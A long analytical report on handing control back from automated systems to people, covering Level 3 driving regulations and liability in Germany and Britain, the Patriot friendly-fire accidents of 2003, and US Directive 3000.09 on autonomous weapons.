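A manufacturer needs to test about 300 participants without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one driver in a hundred fails. Many takeover experiments have tested between 20 and 100 people. In drafting proposals summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, one revision removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on testing the fallback response. Another encourages manufacturers to explain the number of participants they chose and to recruit people who resemble likely users, not just engineering staff.

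The new framework keeps a role for a fallback user. For one class of system, the draft guidance allows the car to hand over control when a police officer or another road-safety agent gives it an instruction. The gaze check covers the areas relevant to driving, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. The user may need to look at one area or several, depending on the system and the situation. This could be a better test than No. 157's, under which looking at the road ahead is always enough, but only if manufacturers and inspectors require the user to look at more than one area when a lane change is likely.

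Some of the fallback rules are still unsettled. The drafting group dropped one explanation because it had not fully explored how two classes of system would differ in bringing themselves to a safer state. The group's list of future work includes switching from automated driving to driver assistance, which No. 157 forbids the car from doing automatically. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that six countries and the European Union asked in November for permission to start preparing amendments, and that the last drafts are due by January 2029.

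### The argument for skipping Level 3

As rules require better automatic stops, the human fallback becomes harder to justify. If a car can always stop safely by itself, it is a Level 4 car and doesn't need a person to be ready. If it can't, it depends on a person in the situations it handles worst, and that person may be slow, asleep or unaware of the traffic. By this argument, Level 3 is either unnecessary or unsafe, and carmakers should skip it.

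Google reached a similar conclusion after its trial with employees, and General Motors and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, take this position today. Bainbridge's advice about failures that unfold within seconds also supports it.

The argument overlooks cars whose automatic stops are fairly safe but not safe enough to rely on every time. For these cars, a human fallback can reduce the risk. Let m be the chance that an automatic stop ends in a crash, h the chance that a human takeover does, and p the share of requests that get no response. The risk per request is then:

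risk = (1 − p) × h + p × m

Asking the driver first is safer than always stopping automatically if a takeover is less likely to end in a crash than an automatic stop is. Suppose one automatic stop in 1,000 ends in a crash, one takeover in 5,000 ends in a crash, and the car stops automatically after the 5% of requests that get no response. Asking first then gives a crash risk of about one in 4,200, compared with one in 1,000 for always stopping automatically. If engineers improve the automatic stop to one crash in 10,000, asking first gives a risk of about one in 5,100, almost twice the risk of always stopping automatically.

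The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for Level 3 depends on whether takeovers or automatic stops are more dangerous. Stopping in a slow queue is probably quite safe, but stopping in the middle lane of a fast motorway may be worse than an awkward takeover. Which is more dangerous can also change during a trip. Fog, for example, may make it harder for the car to reach the shoulder and for the driver to see why the car has requested a takeover.

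Another reply is that a safe stop leaves the occupants short of their destination. Skipping Level 3 removes the need for the driver to respond promptly, but a Level 4 car still hands over at the end of the motorway to someone who may then drive badly. However, it can wait in a safe place until the driver is ready, which a Level 3 car may be unable to do.

Cost used to be a stronger argument for Level 3. A traffic-jam system that stops in its own lane needs less equipment than one that can cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. But the UN rule for speeds above 60 km/h and the Chinese standard both require Level 3 cars to have much of what a Level 4 car needs, including the ability to judge traffic approaching in the next lane. A carmaker that has already paid to develop these capabilities has less to gain from choosing Level 3 over Level 4.

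Until Level 4 cars are on sale to private buyers, however, the usual alternative to Level 3 is Level 2, which relies on the driver to notice the car's mistakes without a takeover request. Mercedes and BMW both went back to Level 2.

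## Who is responsible during a handover

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway issues a takeover request while the driver is reading. The driver looks up after four seconds, and the car crashes after eight. The driver may have done nothing else before the crash, or may have taken the wheel at six seconds. Courts and insurers then have to work out who was driving, who was at fault and who pays.

The UN rules give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the car crashes within eight seconds of the request without any input from the driver, the car has probably malfunctioned or another road user has made a mistake. This does not automatically clear the driver, because a prompt takeover might still have prevented the crash.

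### Germany: still the driver

Germany's Road Traffic Act has included rules for Level 3 since 2017. Under section 1a (reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*), anyone who switches the system on and uses it is still the driver, even while not steering. The human in the example was therefore legally the driver for all eight seconds.

Section 1b allows this driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver must stay receptive enough to resume control at any time. The driver must do so without culpable delay in two situations:

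- The system asks the driver to take over.
- The driver recognises, or obvious circumstances should make the driver recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

The second duty applies even if the car never issues a request. Heavy hail on the roof would probably be obvious to someone reading a book, but a gap in the lane markings would not. A court would have to judge what is obvious to a driver who is looking away, because otherwise drivers would have to keep watching the road despite being allowed to look away.

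The Act doesn't say how many seconds count as a culpable delay, or as the "sufficient" time the system must give the driver. *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), published by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) before the law passed, objected to this gap. After the eight-second crash, the driver could argue that the request came too late, and the carmaker could argue that the driver was too slow.

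A court could use experiments to help decide who was responsible. The driver in the example was slow to look up compared with the highly distracted drivers in the simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues, but not extraordinarily so. About one in ten of those drivers would still not have taken control by the time of the crash.

An amendment to the Act took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *Points trading banned* (Denner, 2026). The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), replaced "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in both sections and left the driver's duties unchanged.

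### Who pays in Germany

In Germany, the victim's compensation does not depend on resolving the dispute over the timing of the handover. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage regardless of fault. The only exception is force majeure, which generally does not include a technical defect. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. This no-fault liability is capped at €10 million for injuries that an automated system causes, twice the usual limit.

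The driver is liable too, unless they can show that they took the necessary care. This presumption of fault applies to compensation, not to criminal charges. In a civil case, the driver in the example therefore has to justify the four seconds before looking up and any delay after that before taking the wheel.

An insurer that has paid can try to recover the money from the carmaker by showing that the car was defective. The research service reports that such claims often fail because software defects are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the system's data. A new EU directive clarifies that software counts as a product. It is also meant to ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

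### Great Britain: immunity until the deadline

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge while an authorised system is driving and that person is in a position to take control. The law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised car must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives.

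The Act's part on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from how the car is driven. PACTS (2024), a transport safety council, describes a transition demand as a timed demand to assume control. The immunity continues after this demand and normally ends when the time allowed, called the transition period, runs out.

If the driver in the example never touched the controls, the result depends on the length of the transition period. With a ten-second period, the driver is still immune when the car crashes after eight seconds. With a seven-second period, the driver is no longer immune, unless the crash results from the car breaching certain approval requirements for handovers.

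If a user-in-charge lost the immunity, prosecutors would still have to show that that person had committed an offence. The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver, but does not attribute the car's behaviour to a person who did not cause it.

A driver who took the wheel after six seconds is less certain of immunity. They are no longer the user-in-charge, but they keep the immunity if something the car did earlier caused the crash and their own poor driving did not contribute to it. The test is whether they drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances".

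A court could excuse a clumsy swerve if it takes into account that the driver looked up only two seconds before taking the wheel. If it instead compares the driver with someone who had been watching the road all along, it would excuse few rough takeovers.

Under the rule, with a ten-second transition period, a driver who does nothing until the crash has full immunity for the way the car was driven, while one who tries to prevent it has only conditional immunity. Hardly anyone would consider this in an emergency, but it is an odd result for a law meant to get people to take over.

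The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or the driver's own condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can still commit an offence. It is also an offence to use the system when the car is in an obviously dangerous state. If this causes a death, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

These rules did not take effect when the Act became law on 20 May 2024. The annotated *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, as not in force on that date. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

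An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

| | Germany | Great Britain, once the immunity is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position while the system drives | The person who switched it on is the driver, with a duty to stay receptive | The user-in-charge is immune from most driving offences |
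| The driver never touches the controls | At fault if the delay was culpable | Immune if the transition period has not ended |
| The driver takes the wheel after 6 s | A court looks at both the delay and the driving | Immune only if the car's earlier behaviour led to the crash and poor driving did not contribute |
| Who pays the victim first | Usually the keeper's insurer | Usually the car's insurer |

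Other countries divide responsibility differently. According to the Swiss accident-prevention centre BFU (2025), drivers in Switzerland ordinarily have to watch the road and may not let go of the steering wheel, and automation relieves them of these duties only within narrow limits. In China, if courts adopted Ji Xuehong's reading of the new technical standard, drivers would not be responsible for a crash after eight seconds without driver input, but the standard is not a liability law.

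### What the recorder has to show

The arguments in the example depend on when things happened. Witnesses can't reliably tell six seconds from eight, and a driver who was reading may not know when the signal began. German law therefore requires a Level 3 car to store its position, when and for how long the system was on, and any takeover requests. These records are meant to show whether the driver took over late or the system malfunctioned.

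UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a log of events such as activation, deactivation, transition demands, emergency manoeuvres and collisions.

| Time in the example | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car issues the request | The driver's duty to take over and the transition period begin |
| 4 s | The driver looks up | It helps show whether the driver was receptive |
| 6 s | The driver may switch off the automation | It shows who was in control at the time of the crash |
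| 8 s | The car crashes | It shows whether the transition period had ended |

The UN log does not record when the driver looks up. The driver-monitoring camera may detect it, but if the car does not save that data, the driver may be unable to prove when they looked up.

The log also doesn't show whether the car should have issued the request earlier. An investigator needs to know when the sensors first detected the problem to determine that. If they detected roadworks 13 seconds before the crash and the software took five seconds to confirm them, the driver may have lost five seconds through no fault of their own. The carmaker probably holds that data, which is one reason insurers find it hard to recover their money.

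The UN rules require logged times to be precise only to the nearest second, with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. If the log records a crash ten seconds after the takeover request, the crash could have happened just before or just after a ten-second transition period ended. Under the British Act, the driver has to prove that the period had not ended, so an imprecise log puts the driver at a disadvantage.

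A driver who relies on the exception for a car that breached its approval requirements has a lighter burden. The driver need only present enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

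Elish starts from the fact that many people control an automated system, including its designers, its managers and the regulators who approve it. After an accident, however, "human error" usually means the operator's error, not theirs. Approval rules can reinforce this. An aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the fault counts as the pilot's alone.

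One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on this model, but not yet on that aircraft.

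In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

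There was some basis for blaming the driver, who had a duty to monitor the road and may have been watching a video. But of everyone who contributed to the crash, only the driver, who had the least influence over the car's design, faced criminal punishment. We can learn little from the case about a Level 3 handover, because the car did not issue a takeover request and the driver was not allowed to look away.

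Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early access to a car's data could similarly protect drivers from hasty blame.

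The British immunity addresses Elish's concern because the driver is not responsible for the car's driving until the transition period ends. But a fixed deadline could have the same effect as the autopilot standard, by making any driver who misses it seem to be the part of the system that failed. With a ten-second transition period, the slowest drivers in Shi's test-track experiment could have lost their immunity.

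German law leaves the driver more exposed to blame, because the person remains the driver throughout and has to rebut a presumption of fault in civil cases. Insurance removes much of the driver's financial risk. But when insurers can't recover their costs from carmakers, all policyholders share those costs through their premiums, much as a driver in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs blame for the system's failures.

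### Why keep a duty on the driver

Removing the driver's duties altogether would also create risks. A Level 3 car needs someone to respond to takeover requests, and a driver with no legal duty to stay awake and in the seat might fall asleep or leave it. Even a slow takeover may be safer than stopping in a fast lane, and the driver may notice a problem that the car has not detected.

Fairness is another reason to hold drivers responsible. They choose to switch the system on, and in return for the free time it gives them, they only have to remain available. Someone who climbs into the back seat or ignores an alarm to finish a film is partly to blame, even if the system is badly designed. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society for what it does.

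These arguments support the readiness requirement in section 1b of the German Act better than they would support a rule that blamed the driver for any crash after a takeover request. The threat of a penalty can persuade drivers to stay in their seats, but it can't make a startled driver understand the traffic in two seconds.

The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, said in 2026 that responsibility should not shift to the user while the system is driving. The user could still have a duty to stay ready. In the example, this rule would protect a driver who never touched the controls, because the system was still driving when the car crashed. A driver who took the wheel after six seconds would need further protection for the last two seconds before the crash, since steering usually takes at least ten seconds to settle.

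## What is known about handing decisions back to weapon operators

A weapon system that has been selecting or engaging targets by itself hands back a decision when it reaches a limit and leaves the next step to its operator. The operator then has to decide whether to use force, often within seconds and without having followed how the situation developed. There is little public evidence about these handbacks. The best-documented accidents with automated weapons, in which American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, did not involve one.

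### When a weapon returns a decision

Four kinds of limit could lead to a handback. The examples are illustrations.

| Limit | Example | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A target the system cannot classify | An aircraft descends like a missile and does not answer an identification signal | Whether it is hostile, and whether to fire or wait |
| A lost sensor or data link | The radar fails, or the link to headquarters drops | Whether the remaining information is good enough to continue |
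| The edge of the permitted area or time | A target leaves the zone that the commander set | Whether to extend the limits or break off |
| A fault | A launcher or guidance computer reports an error | Whether to continue with reduced equipment or shut down |

If the link to the operator fails, the system cannot request a decision. Its designers have to choose in advance whether it will then hold fire, withdraw, or continue attacking targets the operator has already selected.

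Several requests can also arrive at once. If a system hands back six unclassified tracks together and the operator needs ten seconds for each, the last decision comes after a minute, by which time that object may have reached whatever the operator was defending.

Cancelling an automatic attack is an intervention rather than a handback, because the operator starts the change. Requiring the operator to approve every shot is not a handback either, because the decision was always the operator's.

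### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army has used against aircraft and missiles since 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with it for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

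An operator who can't decide and does nothing therefore prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. Neither mode is designed to deal with the clear cases and hand the doubtful ones back to the operator. Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for people to control directly. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much after that war.

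### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile.

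The computer classified the aircraft, but the crew decided to fire, as the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. The British board of inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without its own link to battalion headquarters, not that the missile launched itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

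The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that this equipment failed and that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures.

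A faster response from the crew would not have helped. The British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

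This arrangement failed on 2 April near Karbala, in central Iraq. By Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile for the interceptor's seeker to detect, and it detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, whose pilot died.

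The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings, which help explain why nobody stopped the engagement. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The same interference may have misled both batteries, and the centre made its own judgement after hearing from the first, so the agreement among the three may have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

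Accounts differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post reports an order to launch two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story on NBC News Clone, quotes the findings as describing an order to bring the battery to "launch status" in a way that violated procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better.

They also leave different impressions of who was blamed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch, though Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. These accounts are compatible if the reprimand was recommended but never imposed.

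### Why neither was a handback

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| Who had authority to act | The battery crew, in self-defence | The command post, which controlled when launchers became ready |
| Last human action before launch | The crew launched the missile | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready |
| What the person intended | To destroy a missile | To prepare to fire, by Hawley's account |
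| Direction of control | The crew kept the decision to fire | The decision to fire passed from people to the machine |

In the F/A-18 accident, control passed from people to the weapon system, the opposite of a handback. The standby order had given people a veto, and the tactical director removed it without realising that the system, in automatic mode, would then fire. This resembles a driver switching on an automated system without knowing what it will do.

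Hawley links both accidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, while the British report describes the crew launching a missile at the Tornado. Even if Hawley is right about the mode, the system would have fired with the crew's consent or without their objection, and it did not hand a decision back to anyone.

Press accounts have still grouped Patriot with failed handovers. Freedburg (2017), writing for Breaking Defense, listed it with Tesla cars and Airbus jets as machines that killed people because their operators could not switch quickly enough from watching to directing. This description doesn't fit the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who acted within the minute they had but made the wrong decision.

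In a more recent accident, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea in December 2024. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* describes how the ship fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other, while its data links and identification systems were working badly. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), word of a possible mistake then spread through the strike group for minutes without anyone giving an order. This was not a handback either, because people were already making the decisions. Degraded links could trigger a handback, but here they seem to have left those people with bad information.

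### Hours of watching and a minute to judge

The Patriot accidents are still useful evidence about what follows a handback, because the operators had to judge quickly after relying on automation. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and in 2004 he asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right time.

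Hawley interprets the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to get back into the loop. During the quiet hours, operators have less to do but more indicators of the system's condition to watch. Because nothing unusual happens and the system keeps working, they stop making sensible checks. When a threatening track appears, they have to work out what else is in the air, whether the track could be friendly, and how the computer classified it. Someone who hasn't kept track of the airspace can't do much of this in a minute, and accepting the computer's answer is much easier.

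Poor training made this more likely. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had revealed classification problems, but that the warnings did not reach the crews' training. Units practised fixed drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

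The crews also had some reason to trust the system. Of 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so an operator who accepted every target would have been right nine times. The Army considered the 18% error rate unacceptable, but 11 engagements are too few to measure it well. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 2% to 52%.

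The rate is also much lower when measured against all the friendly aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, and estimated that a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. A system that made one fatal mistake per 500,000 occasions would still be expected to cause two accidents in a million. The board thought a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control.

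Some evidence for Hawley's explanation predates the accidents. An unpublished paper from 1992 had warned the Army about using Patriot this way, and a member of the investigating team later told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened. But two accidents can't show how much boredom contributed compared with poor training, missing communications and loose rules. The British board did not include lack of vigilance among the eight contributory factors it named in the Tornado accident. The crew noticed the track in time to fire at it but lacked the information and training to doubt it, and staying alert would not have given them either.

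The remedies have drawbacks too. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and wants crews to learn through experience when to trust the system. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to query the computer's classification. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

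### What experiments add

Laboratory experiments can separate some of the causes that combine in an accident. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people make targeting decisions in a simulated command task, with different kinds of computer support. Reliable support shortened their decisions. When usually reliable support was wrong, accuracy fell more if the computer had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. On this evidence, a weapon that hands an uncertain targeting decision back to its operator should show the underlying data as well as its recommendation.

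Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) studied people supervising several unmanned air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and notice changes on a map. They worked without help, with constant automatic target recognition, or with target recognition that came on only when they began to miss changes. Both kinds of help improved situation awareness and reduced workload compared with no help. Help that came on only when needed reduced workload and improved the detection of changes more than constant help did.

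That experiment supports changing the level of automation during a mission, but mainly to relieve an overloaded operator. A handback adds work, at a time determined by the machine's limits, and could do harm if the operator is already busy with another vehicle. Neither experiment measured how people cope when a system that has been working alone abruptly returns a decision to use force.

### The missing response times

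Hardly any public data exist on how long weapon operators take to respond to a handback. The only comparable figure in the official findings on Patriot is the one minute available to the crew that shot down the Tornado. It measures how long the crew had, not how long they took to respond, and the event was not a handback. The figure doesn't show when the crew noticed the symbol, how long they spent checking it, or how a different crew would have done, so it can't be used to estimate average response times or those of the slowest operators.

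Secrecy accounts for part of the gap. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot investigation but classified the full report, and the Army's accident reports are also classified. Armed forces may therefore have measurements that outsiders can't see. Real engagements are also rare, and investigations that begin after a death miss the handbacks that went well.

Even a good set of response times would need a record of whether each decision was right, since the crew that shot down the Tornado decided quickly but wrongly.

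### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

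| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a limit | If the system cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing | How much time the operator should have |
| Interface | Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and it must give transparent feedback on the system's status | Whether the operator is paying attention |
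| Activation and deactivation | Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | How quickly a function must stop |
| Degraded communications | The directive lists them as a possible cause of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures | What the weapon should do when the link drops |

The directive comes closest to describing a handback in its rule on reaching a limit. Under that rule, the weapon may not continue the engagement without the extra input, which implies that it must stop if nobody answers. But the rule applies only if the system detects that it has reached a limit. Both Patriot accidents began with a confident misclassification, which would not have triggered the rule.

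The rule on interfaces is more relevant to the F/A-18 accident. A display showing that the next launcher to become ready would fire automatically might have stopped the tactical director from giving the order. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also required an understandable interface, but the 2023 revision added the example of showing who performs which action.

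The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from starting to select its own targets if its communications link failed. The 2023 revision has no separate rule for this, but its definitions partly cover the case, since a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous. Senior officials would normally have to approve such a weapon before development and again before it entered service.

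Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that senior review, provided they select only equipment as targets, not people. The operators of these weapons are likely to have the least time to judge. The systems must still meet the general rules on interfaces and testing, but the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to respond and does not require the system to check that the operator is ready.

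A requirement for human judgement can also have little effect in practice. Hawley found that developers and users of air defence systems treated an older requirement for "positive human control" as met if someone was sitting at the console. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

The wording may change again. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision kept the core of the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, and the definition was still in dispute in July 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them.

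## Which driving findings apply to weapons

Researchers have measured thousands of takeovers in cars but have published hardly any comparable data on weapons, which makes the driving results tempting to borrow. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) draws lessons from cars because people who use highly automated systems face similar problems in both fields. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) gives a more practical reason: armed forces rarely share performance problems, while companies testing self-driving cars in the United States have to report their crashes.

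Driving data is easy to get, but that doesn't make driving similar to using a weapon. Cummings also mainly compares how software misreads its surroundings, not how people take over control. Each finding about people therefore has to be checked separately before it is applied to weapons, and the general patterns transfer better than the specific takeover times.

### A quick response does not show understanding

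Drivers often take control several seconds before they check a mirror. If weapon operators behave similarly, how quickly they press a key is a poor measure of whether they are ready to decide on the use of force.

Air France Flight 447 supports this better than the Patriot accidents do, because the autopilot actually handed back control. One pilot responded, but wrongly. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* adds that the normal flight mode would have overridden his dangerous inputs, but the emergency mode allowed them. The crew had experienced that mode only in simulations. The handback therefore removed a safeguard while giving the crew a difficult task.

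*Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives a military example, though it concerns routine approvals. It cites reports of officers who took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system, and who used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They did not examine or understand how the system had classified the person.

The takeover times measured in driving are unlikely to apply to weapons. A driver who looks up sees the road, but a weapon operator sees symbols from the system that has just reached its limit. The operator could take longer than a driver to understand the situation, or less time if the display shows exactly what is in doubt. Puscas describes a proposed design in which the system alerts the operator that it needs input or cannot give an answer. But an expert interviewed for the study said that making sense of a sudden event after a quiet period is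 difficult "no matter how good the interface is".

### Slow operators matter more than the average

In Shi's test-track experiment, 5 of 38 drivers took more than ten seconds to resume control. A weapon designer should likewise ask how long the slowest operators need and how many never reach a sound decision, since a single failure can kill people.

Response times probably have a long tail for both driving and weapons, though the tail may be shorter for weapons. Armed forces select their operators, train them and limit their shifts, whereas a carmaker sells to anyone who can afford the car. Armed forces can also monitor operators more closely than most drivers would accept. Puscas cites air traffic control simulations that used eye movements to measure mental load.

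These measures would not remove every slow response. Some people are better than others at staying vigilant, but Puscas notes that even carefully selected and trained people err more often the longer they spend on supervisory tasks.

### Urgency can hide a bad decision

Drivers given less time to take over tend to act sooner but perform worse. A hurried weapon operator might similarly accept the computer's classification without checking it. The crew that shot down the Tornado fits this pattern, although missing information and poor training also contributed to the shootdown.

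Hurried mistakes are easier to detect and correct in driving than in weapons operation. Braking too hard or swerving shows up in the car's data, and the driver can often correct it. A weapons operator can press a button calmly and still destroy the wrong aircraft, so researchers have to compare each decision with what the target actually was. A useful experiment would show operators the same ambiguous track with different time budgets. The driving results suggest that accuracy would fall as time ran short, but not by how much.

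Published figures for Patriot do not fill this gap, because they describe only the time available to operators. Puscas cites earlier work by Cummings in which operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution, while the British inquiry reported that the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado had about a minute. The two figures may cover different parts of an engagement.

### Practice helps if the answer varies

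Drivers resumed control about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. Armed forces can use this finding by ordering crews to rehearse handbacks regularly, which a carmaker cannot require of its customers.

But some of the drivers' improvement may have come from expecting another request. A crew that rehearses the same missile attack every week could learn that firing is always right. Rehearsals would need to include friendly aircraft, false tracks and long periods in which nothing happens.

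Training also has limits that driving experiments do not show. Puscas points out that a system that keeps learning may behave differently in the field than it did in training, so operators could become skilled at handling an outdated version. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that even among highly trained users such as pilots, interfaces contribute to automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer.

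### Differences that driving experiments leave out

Most drivers have years of practice and can keep a car in its lane with little thought. A weapon operator has to identify an object, apply the rules of engagement and judge whether an attack is lawful, which includes telling civilians from combatants and weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Findings about how long steering takes to settle therefore have no direct equivalent in weapon operation, but findings about lost situation awareness do.

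**Simultaneous requests.** A driver normally has to take over in one situation at a time, whereas an air defence operator may have to take over several tracks at once. Response times measured with single requests would therefore underestimate how long the operator needs.

A crew can divide the work, with one person watching the airspace while another checks a track. If two operators each miss 5% of requests, independently of each other, both will miss only 0.25%. But two people on the same quiet shift may tire together, which would raise that figure. A second person also adds little protection against a false track if both rely on the same faulty data, as the Patriot units in the F/A-18 accident may have done.

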